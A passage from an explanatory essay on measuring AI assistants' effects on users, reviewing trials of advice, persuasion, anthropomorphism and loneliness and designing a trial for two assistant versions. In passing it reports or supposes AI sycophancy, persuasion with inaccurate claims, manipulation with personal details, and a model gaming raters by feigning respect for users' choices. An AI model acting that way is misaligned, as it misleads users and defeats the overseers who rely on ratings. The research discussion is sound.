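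How well the predictions worked also depended on what the assistant was doing. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when the assistant used personal details for a harmful aim. All four models had their lowest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.34, when the assistant used those details for a beneficial aim. Giving the models the participants' personality scores and backgrounds barely improved their predictions, except for DeepSeek's.

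When the researchers repeated the experiment with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistant, beliefs moved by almost the same average amount, 15.8 points. That makes it less likely that the size of the changes was specific to GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that a proxy fitted to one assistant's conversations would work on another's. All the second ratings came straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

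### Human-like behaviour and users' perceptions

Proxies can predict an outcome better when it is more directly related to the text. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, which measures how often a chatbot shows 14 behaviours that could make it seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings. A language model plays the user for five turns, and three other models judge the chatbot's replies.

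To check these scores against people's perceptions, the team had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants rated the first version 4 on average and the second 3.25. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the first version would have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

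Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated how much their wording treated it as a person. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the typical participant was 33% more likely to frame the more human-like version as human. But if their test included everyone, its result implies that the same comparison of random pairs would give only about 52%, where 50% means no difference. AnthroBench's scores therefore matched people's answers about human-likeness much better than they matched people's own descriptions of the chatbot.

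The two versions were also very different by design. The four ordinary models the team tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had similar profiles, and nobody checked whether small differences in their scores would match what users perceive. The experiment changed many behaviours at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also measured only how people saw the chatbot. Seeing a chatbot as human-like might lead someone to trust it too much or tell it secrets, but testing this would take another study.

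AnthroBench's results are also a reason to judge more than the first reply, since for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. If Warm starts claiming to have feelings in its third reply, none of the 200 judgements will reflect it.

### When the model knows the answer and the user gets it wrong

For questions with a correct answer, the obvious proxy for a model's effect on users is how often the model answers correctly on its own. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared this with how often people answered correctly with the model's help. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and morality from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Participants chatted with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also asked each model every question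 50 times with no user involved.

On its own, GPT-4o scored an average of 25 percentage points higher than Llama. With users, the gap was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. The benchmark correctly predicted which model would do better with users but greatly overestimated the difference. This matters to anyone deciding whether the better model is worth its price.

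Across individual questions, the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy had a correlation of about 0.45. Only a few people answered each question, so part of the mismatch must be noise. But Chang and colleagues calculated that if users had been exactly as accurate as the model, the same amount of noise would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains little of the gap.

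The transcripts also help explain why users' accuracy differed from the model's. Users entered the question almost word for word, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. When a user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, GPT-4o had given that user the right answer only 36% of the time. In the other cases, the user had often asked a slightly different question or left out something important. People using Llama, a weak model, were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%.

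The losses were larger in a medical trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked which health service they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted.

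| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right service about as often as people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out details the model needed, and only 7 of those users added more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their rate when tested alone. That is still about twice as often as users named one in their final answers, so many users must have read a correct suggestion and not used it. Users had little help in choosing among the suggestions, since the models gave an average of 2.21 conditions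 per conversation and only 34% were correct.

A blind rater could easily give such a conversation a good score, because the right condition appears in the text and the rater can't see that the user later wrote down a different one.

The trial used models from 2024, and its participants imagined their symptoms. People who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would also do better. The percentages could be quite different today, but good test scores alone wouldn't show that the gap has closed.

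### Simulated users

If tests are misleading because they leave out the user, a developer could add a simulated user. Bean and colleagues tried this by having a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. The simulated patients also varied too little, choosing the right service either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

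When the simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing a service in one scenario than in another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the estimates showed no relationship between simulated and real performance. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model. For GPT-4o, the margin of error is wide enough that a 10-point difference in the simulation could correspond to a real difference of about 3 points in either direction.

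Chang and colleagues had more success by training a simulator on real conversations. They trained it on conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159. Before training, the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy was 0.41 with GPT-4o and 0.39 with Llama. Training raised these figures to 0.63 and 0.65.

For Llama, the simulator improved only slightly on a much simpler proxy, the model's accuracy without any user, which already had a correlation of 0.61 on the test questions. For GPT-4o, the proxy's correlation was 0.49, so the simulator added more. The test used new questions but the same two models, so it remains unknown whether the simulator could predict how well people would do with a third model.

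### What ImpactBench is good for

MIT Media Lab's ImpactBench tests models for behaviours that could affect people's health, learning or relationships, rather than just for correct answers. Its 809 metrics include positive ones, which describe something a model should do, such as recommending professional mental health support, and negative ones, which describe something it should avoid, such as making value judgements on the user's behalf. Each of the ten models had six simulated conversations per metric, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

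The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of cases and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. The simulated users deliberately put the models under pressure, so these rates aren't estimates of how the models behave in ordinary use.

The labels "positive" and "negative" are assumptions about what helps people. For example, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement in only 1.7% of the relevant cases, but an assistant that ends its reply with a question may be prolonging the conversation needlessly or finding out something it needs to know. The woman whose friend has gone quiet would probably get better advice from an assistant that asked what the argument was about.

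Outside experts gave 297 ratings covering 18 of the metrics, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases. Agreement among the experts ranged from an α of 0.121 to 0.538, depending on the metric. Where experts barely agree, a match with their majority is weak evidence that the judge is right, because another panel might have had a different majority. The experts judged transcripts, so their agreement doesn't make the scores a direct measure of effects on users, as MIT Media Lab accepts.

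A benchmark like this is still useful, because a developer doesn't always need to measure an effect on users before fixing a model. If a model confirms a user's delusion or recommends medication without involving a clinician, that is reason enough to change it. The developer can also run the same scenarios on each new version and look for sudden changes. A similar test for sycophancy might have given OpenAI a reason to delay its flattering version of GPT-4o, even without an estimate of how many users it would harm.

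ImpactBench also detects failures that develop gradually. In one conversation, a model helped a user weigh a job offer in a balanced way, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down. In another, a model began by asking for a student's ideas and ended up writing the whole essay.

Researchers can also use the scores to choose what to measure in people. Supporting learning was the models' weakest area, with pass rates of 45.9% on positive metrics and 16.3% on negative ones, so a trial that tests whether students learn less with these models would be worth funding.

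An average over many metrics is more reliable than the result on any single metric, because each metric is tested with only six conversations. A model that passes three of the six could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

### A validation study for Plain and Warm

The company could find out whether blind ratings predict anything about its own users by collecting ratings and outcomes for the same conversations:

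1. Recruit 400 users who have recently quarrelled with a friend. Ask how serious the quarrel is and how the friendship stands on a scale from 0 to 100, then let chance decide whether each person talks to Plain or Warm.
2. A month later, ask again how the friendship stands.
3. Have five raters score each conversation from 1 to 7 for how much good they expect it to do. The raters shouldn't know which version the person used or what happened afterwards.
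4. Correlate the average rating of each conversation with the later state of the friendship.

The raters score conversations one at a time because each user has only one. Reading 400 conversations would exhaust one rater, so the company should divide them among many raters.

A simple correlation could mislead the company, because minor quarrels may get both better ratings and better endings. It should therefore also fit

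later state = a + b × (earlier state) + c × (seriousness) + d × (rating) + error.

If d is clearly above zero, the ratings predict something the company didn't know before the conversation began. The belief predictions in PUPPET lack this comparison.

With 400 conversations, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.39. With 40, the number of requests in the company's original test, the interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.56, so the company could hardly tell whether the proxy was useful.

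Noise in either measure also limits how high the correlation can go:

highest expected r = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.2, the average of five raters has a reliability of (5 × 0.2)/(1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 0.56. If the outcome's reliability is 0.7, the highest expected correlation is √(0.56 × 0.7), or about 0.62. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then be about half of what even a perfect proxy could achieve. A larger panel would raise the limit.

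These checks test the ratings across conversations. To test them across systems, the company needs more than two versions, because a useless proxy would pick the better of Plain and Warm half the time by chance. It could make eight versions that differ in tone, length and how readily they side with the user, then check whether the versions with higher ratings also leave friendships in a better state. It should use some of the versions to decide how to combine the ratings and keep the rest for the final test.

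This would take far more than 400 users, because splitting 400 among eight versions leaves only 50 for each. If the friendship scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, each version's average would be uncertain by about ±7 points, which is probably more than the differences between versions. Reducing the uncertainty to ±2 points would take about 600 users per version, or 4,800 altogether.

If the company only wants to choose between Plain and Warm, it would do better to compare their users' friendships directly. Validating the ratings as a proxy makes sense if it plans to rely on them for many later versions. Even then, it should keep measuring outcomes for some users of each new version, especially if it trains the assistant to get higher ratings. A model trained that way might learn to end every reply with "but the decision is yours" after pushing the user towards one choice. Raters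 might then score it higher for respecting users' judgement, although it would be no better for its users.

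## How are effects on users measured directly?

To find out whether Warm is better for its users than Plain, the company can run a randomised trial, in which it assigns users to a version at random and compares what happens to them. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured, such as how forgiving the users' friends are. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the version they used is probably the cause.

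### A trial of Plain and Warm

The company first chooses an outcome and decides when to measure it. A week after the conversation, it could ask users whether they have contacted the friend. People can answer that more reliably than "How much did the advice help you?", although some will misremember or give the answer they think the company wants. But contact is only part of what matters. A user might get in touch to continue the argument, and friends who make up within a week may later fall out again. The company could ask again after three months, but it should name one main outcome in advance.

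It then chooses a comparison, which determines what question the trial can answer:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Another version of the assistant | Which version is better for users? |
| No assistant | Are users better off than if they had done whatever they would normally do? |
| A chat about an unrelated subject | Does discussing the problem have an effect beyond that of chatting with an AI? |

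The company has to choose between two versions, so it compares Plain with Warm. The comparison won't show whether either is worth using, because both might do harm if they replace a call to a sister who knows the friend.

A computer then assigns each person to one version for the whole trial. If it assigned conversations instead, someone could ask Plain on Monday and Warm on Tuesday, and nobody could tell which had led to the apology on Wednesday. Neither the users nor the person who collects their answers needs to know who has which version. If two people who have quarrelled both sign up, the advice one gets can change the other's outcome, so the company should enrol only one of them.

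The company should follow up everyone, including people who stopped using the assistant, and analyse them in the group they were randomly assigned to (*intention-to-treat analysis*). Suppose 400 people get each version, and 200 of those given Plain (50%) but only 160 of those given Warm (40%) contact the friend within a week. Perhaps Warm told people that the friend would almost certainly reply, so they waited.

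Suppose also that 100 of Warm's users were too angry for sympathy and closed the chat after one message, and that only 20 of them contacted the friend. If the company excluded all 100 because they "didn't really use Warm", Warm's rate would rise to 140 out of 300, or 47%, and most of the difference would disappear. But the remaining 300 people would no longer be comparable with Plain's 400, because Plain's group would still include its angriest people.

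Some people won't answer the follow-up question. Suppose 20 are missing from each group and the other 380 contact their friends at the same rates of 50% and 40%. In the worst case for Plain, none of its missing users contacted the friend and all of Warm's did. Plain's rate would then be 47.5% and Warm's 43%, so Plain would stay ahead. If 60 were missing from each group, the worst case would be 42.5% for Plain and 49% for Warm, and the order would reverse. Such extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the result depends on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

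### How many users does a trial need?

In a trial, each user contributes one main outcome however long they talk to the assistant, so the sample size is the number of people. For two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ contact the friend, the number needed in each group is

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

At the 5% significance level and 80% power, the two z values add up to 2.80, and their sum squared is about 7.85. With rates of 50% and 40%, n is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 385 people per group.

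For an outcome on a scale, such as how the friendship stands from 0 to 100, researchers often describe the difference between groups as a *standardised difference*, d, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. The formula becomes

n ≈ 2 × 7.85/d² = 15.7/d².

If friendship scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point difference is a Cohen's d of 0.2, and the company needs about 393 people per group to detect it.

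| Difference to detect | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% against 40% | 385 |
| 50% against 45% | 1,562 |
| d = 0.5 | 63 |
| d = 0.2 | 393 |
| d = 0.1 | 1,570 |

Measuring the friendship before the conversation can reduce the required sample. If earlier and later scores have a correlation r, adjusting for the earlier score multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 reduces it from 393 people to about 200. Dropout means the company has to recruit more people. To finish with 385 people per group after losing 15%, it has to recruit about 453 per group.

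The blind test needed five raters and 40 requests, whereas the trial needs at least 770 people who have recently quarrelled with a friend, and a week's wait, to detect a fairly large difference in one outcome.

### The trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight groups, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The model's instructions varied across these eight groups in whether they stressed safety, asked the model for concrete advice, and included personal details about the participant. The ninth group talked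 about a hobby or interest.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, because GPT-4o makes suggestions about hobbies too. Discussing a problem therefore added about 16 percentage points. This difference is hard to interpret, since trying a new board game and asking for a pay rise are very different ways of following advice. The answers were also self-reports that nobody checked.

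Giving the model personal details raised the share of participants who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The details included only demographics and questionnaire answers, so Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a memory of many conversations could have more influence.

The team combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as scores of this kind usually do, any average benefit over chatting about a hobby was probably very small.

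Without the hobby group, the same data could easily have suggested that the advice worked. At follow-up, well-being had improved by 0.11 more among people who said they had followed advice about a problem than among those who hadn't. But among people who had talked about hobbies, the gap was 0.17. Following advice may do people good whatever it concerns, or people who act on advice may already have been more motivated to change. Some participants may also have been inclined to tell researchers both that they had followed the advice and that they felt better.

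Some people get worse over any three weeks, and the comparison also helps avoid mistaking this for harm from AI advice. In each group, including the people who had chatted about hobbies, about 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, by measures such as crossing the threshold that suggests a disorder. However, the hobby group was only about a ninth of the sample, so the comparison has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points and could have missed a modest increase in harm.

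Every group in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without the conversation. The paper's summary says that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but the comparison was with people who had just spent 20 minutes talking about a hobby. According to the paper's discussion section, the hobby conversation temporarily lifted people's well-being, so the advice may simply have failed to give them the same lift.

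### Ethical limits and rare harms

Researchers can't ethically expose people to advice they know is dangerous, so Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every reply. If it flagged one as potentially harmful, GPT-4o wrote another. The team later judged that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without this check. The trial therefore tested GPT-4o with a safeguard that ordinary users didn't have.

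The filter was 96% accurate on test examples that were either safe or clearly harmful. Its accuracy on borderline advice is harder to judge. The experts whose ratings trained it agreed poorly with one another (κ between 0.11 and 0.35), and the team excluded the graders who agreed least and the most disputed examples.

A trial of this size can't reliably detect very rare harms, even without a filter. If a chatbot caused a breakdown in one of every 10,000 users, a trial with 2,302 people would have about a one-in-five chance of including even one case. Luettgau and colleagues put the number of GPT-4o's users at about 800 million, and at the same rate, 80,000 of them would have a breakdown. To detect an increase from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 with 80% power, researchers would need about 235,000 people per group.

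The people most at risk are the least likely to be in the study. The participants were members of an online panel who discussed a problem once, because the study asked them to. Someone who turns to a chatbot night after night in a crisis might respond very differently. Payment helped reduce dropout. The team paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the second, and about 95% of participants came back.

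### Four weeks of chatting with ChatGPT

Some effects might appear only after repeated use. Researchers from MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about a personal topic each day, an impersonal one, or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and *problematic use*, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

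The study is a randomised trial, but only some of its findings have the support of randomisation. These are from the paper's March 2025 version:

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People talked longer with the engaging voice (6.16 minutes a day) and the neutral voice (5.56) than by text (4.35) | Random assignment |
| At the same daily duration, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users | Random assignment, weakened by the adjustment for duration |
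| People who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw others less | Correlation |
| Across all groups, loneliness fell slightly and so did time with other people | Change over time, with no group of non-users |

Adjusting for duration is a problem because the format affected how long people talked. Six minutes a day is more than average for users of a text chatbot but ordinary for users of the engaging voice. If people who talk unusually long for their format tend to be having a bad month, text users at six minutes would be having a worse month on average than voice users at six minutes. Voice would then look beneficial even if it did nothing. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, whatever their duration, would avoid this.

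The estimated differences were also small. Loneliness was 0.04 lower with the neutral voice than with text. If this figure is in points on the questionnaire's 1-to-4 scale, it is about a twentieth of the standard deviation of participants' scores at the start.

The link between heavy use and loneliness could run in either direction. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain the finding. But the adjustment can't account for what happened during the month. If someone's partner moved out in the second week, they might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers could randomly assign some people a daily limit on use.

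Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but that isn't evidence that ChatGPT helped either. Fang and colleagues point out that everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the study can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

OpenAI says the trial was designed to find the causal effects of both the chatbot's features and "types of usage". That is accurate for the formats and topics, which were randomly assigned, but not for the amount of use, which participants chose. In a companion study described by MIT Media Lab, researchers compared what ordinary users said about ChatGPT in surveys with the content of their conversations. This comparison can show which users seem attached to the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot caused the attachment.

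Participants talked for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. So even the correlations provide little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

### What large persuasion experiments can detect

Changes in belief are easier to study in large numbers of people than changes in friendships or loneliness, because a person can rate an opinion, have a conversation and rate the opinion again in a few minutes. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with British adults. They report 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once because they took part in more than one experiment. There were 42,357 individuals.

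Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's position relative to the control group.

The large number of participants let the team measure small effects precisely. Giving the model information about the participant made it more persuasive by 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A study with a hundredth as many people would have had an interval ten times as wide, from about −1.7 to 2.5, and couldn't have shown whether personal information helped, hurt or did nothing. The effect was real but small compared with others in these experiments, though some people fear that AI will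 persuade mainly by tailoring messages to individuals.

Instructing the model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect. Conversations with this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers also had one language model extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and another check them by searching the web. The second model, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were rated that way, compared with 78% under other instructions.

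People also tended to say they learned more in the conditions that persuaded them more. A user's feeling that they learned something from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that what they learned was true.

False claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the team told one model to make up information, the model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims was also not linked to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Producing many facts quickly may just lead a model to make more mistakes.

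When the team contacted some participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on their opinions remained. Measuring opinions only at the end of the conversation would have greatly overstated the lasting change.

Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after random assignment without giving a final rating, and the rate seems to have differed between conditions. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming these people's opinions hadn't changed, and the main results held. Because so few ratings were missing, other plausible assumptions would probably have made little difference.

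Paid participants are a bigger obstacle to applying the results elsewhere. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average, so many must have found the conversation interesting. However, they had still signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life. A chatbot that moves its users' opinions by 10 points will have little effect on an election if hardly anyone talks to it.

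### When the model changes before the results appear

The same experiments show why a trial's results may not apply to a later version of a model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8, but the newer version's share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in the last stages of training.

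Luettgau and colleagues ran their advice trial in July 2025 with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. By the time the paper appeared in November, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the standard model in ChatGPT. The company that makes Plain and Warm will have the same problem if it spends two months recruiting people and three months following them up.

Whenever the company releases a new version, it could keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old one for a while to get a fresh comparison. It could also test features that later versions are likely to share, such as Warm's habit of predicting that the friend will reply. If users who don't see that prediction contact their friends more often, the company will have a good reason to remove it from Warm's successor too, although it should check that the effect persists.

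### What makes a change good or bad?

A trial can show that Warm makes people less likely to contact a friend, but not whether they should have contacted one. This problem is worse for political opinions, because people disagree about which changes would be improvements. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard that doesn't require agreement on the right answer. It tests whether a chatbot changes opinions in the same way as a *deliberative poll*. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing materials, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts with competing views. Organisers survey their opinions before and after.

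The idea is that most people could accept deliberation as a fair way to change someone's mind, whatever the result. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction, that is some evidence that its influence is benign.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls in the United States. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a topic covered by some of the proposals, and the rest chatted about travel. The travel chats were a useful control because half the topics concerned AI chatbots, and using a chatbot might itself change what people think about chatbots.

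Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was significant for the questions about AI (p = 0.01) and for those about American politics (p = 0.02). It wasn't significant among people who had talked about travel, and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issues caused the similarity. This is plausible, but the travel group was a third of the size, so its results were noisier, and the difference in significance doesn't establish that the groups differ.

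The models matched the polls less well on the spread of opinions. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 on an 11-point scale after deliberation, but it rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the conversations didn't do. The wider spread may partly be chance, since the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

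Averages can hide this kind of difference. Suppose two people rate their support for a proposal at 4 and 6, for an average of 5. After deliberation they might rate it 5 and 6, and after talking to a chatbot, 3 and 8. The average rises to 5.5 in both cases, but the chatbot has pushed them further apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but they didn't test this.

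A model could also match the polls by giving people false information. It might invent statistics to persuade people to support solar power, which would move the average in the approved direction. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is a realistic concern, because claims were often less accurate in the conditions that changed opinions the most. A developer using the standard should also check the accuracy of the conversations.

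Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the polls aren't a perfect guide either. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and polls become outdated. If a model tells people about important evidence that appeared after a poll, it may rightly move them in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each such disagreement and advise against training models to match the polls.

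Because of these limits, the benchmark is more useful for finding suspicious changes than for certifying that a model's influence is good. For example, if a model consistently moved people against the direction of the polls on questions where its developer stood to gain, that would deserve an explanation.

The study also compared effects with users' opinions of the conversations. Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than other models on most of the same qualities. Yet the researchers found no reliable differences in how the six models changed people's beliefs. They tested each topic separately, with only about 43 people per model, which is enough to detect only large differences, so the effects might still differ.

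The company has no deliberative poll to use as a standard for Plain and Warm, so it needs a different one. It could ask users at the start what they want to happen and later record whether it did. That would work well for the woman if she wants her friend back, but less well for the man who gave away a secret if he wants his friend to admit to overreacting. With everyone's consent, the company could also ask the friends how the friendship is going, but those most hurt by the quarrel would probably be the least willing to answer.
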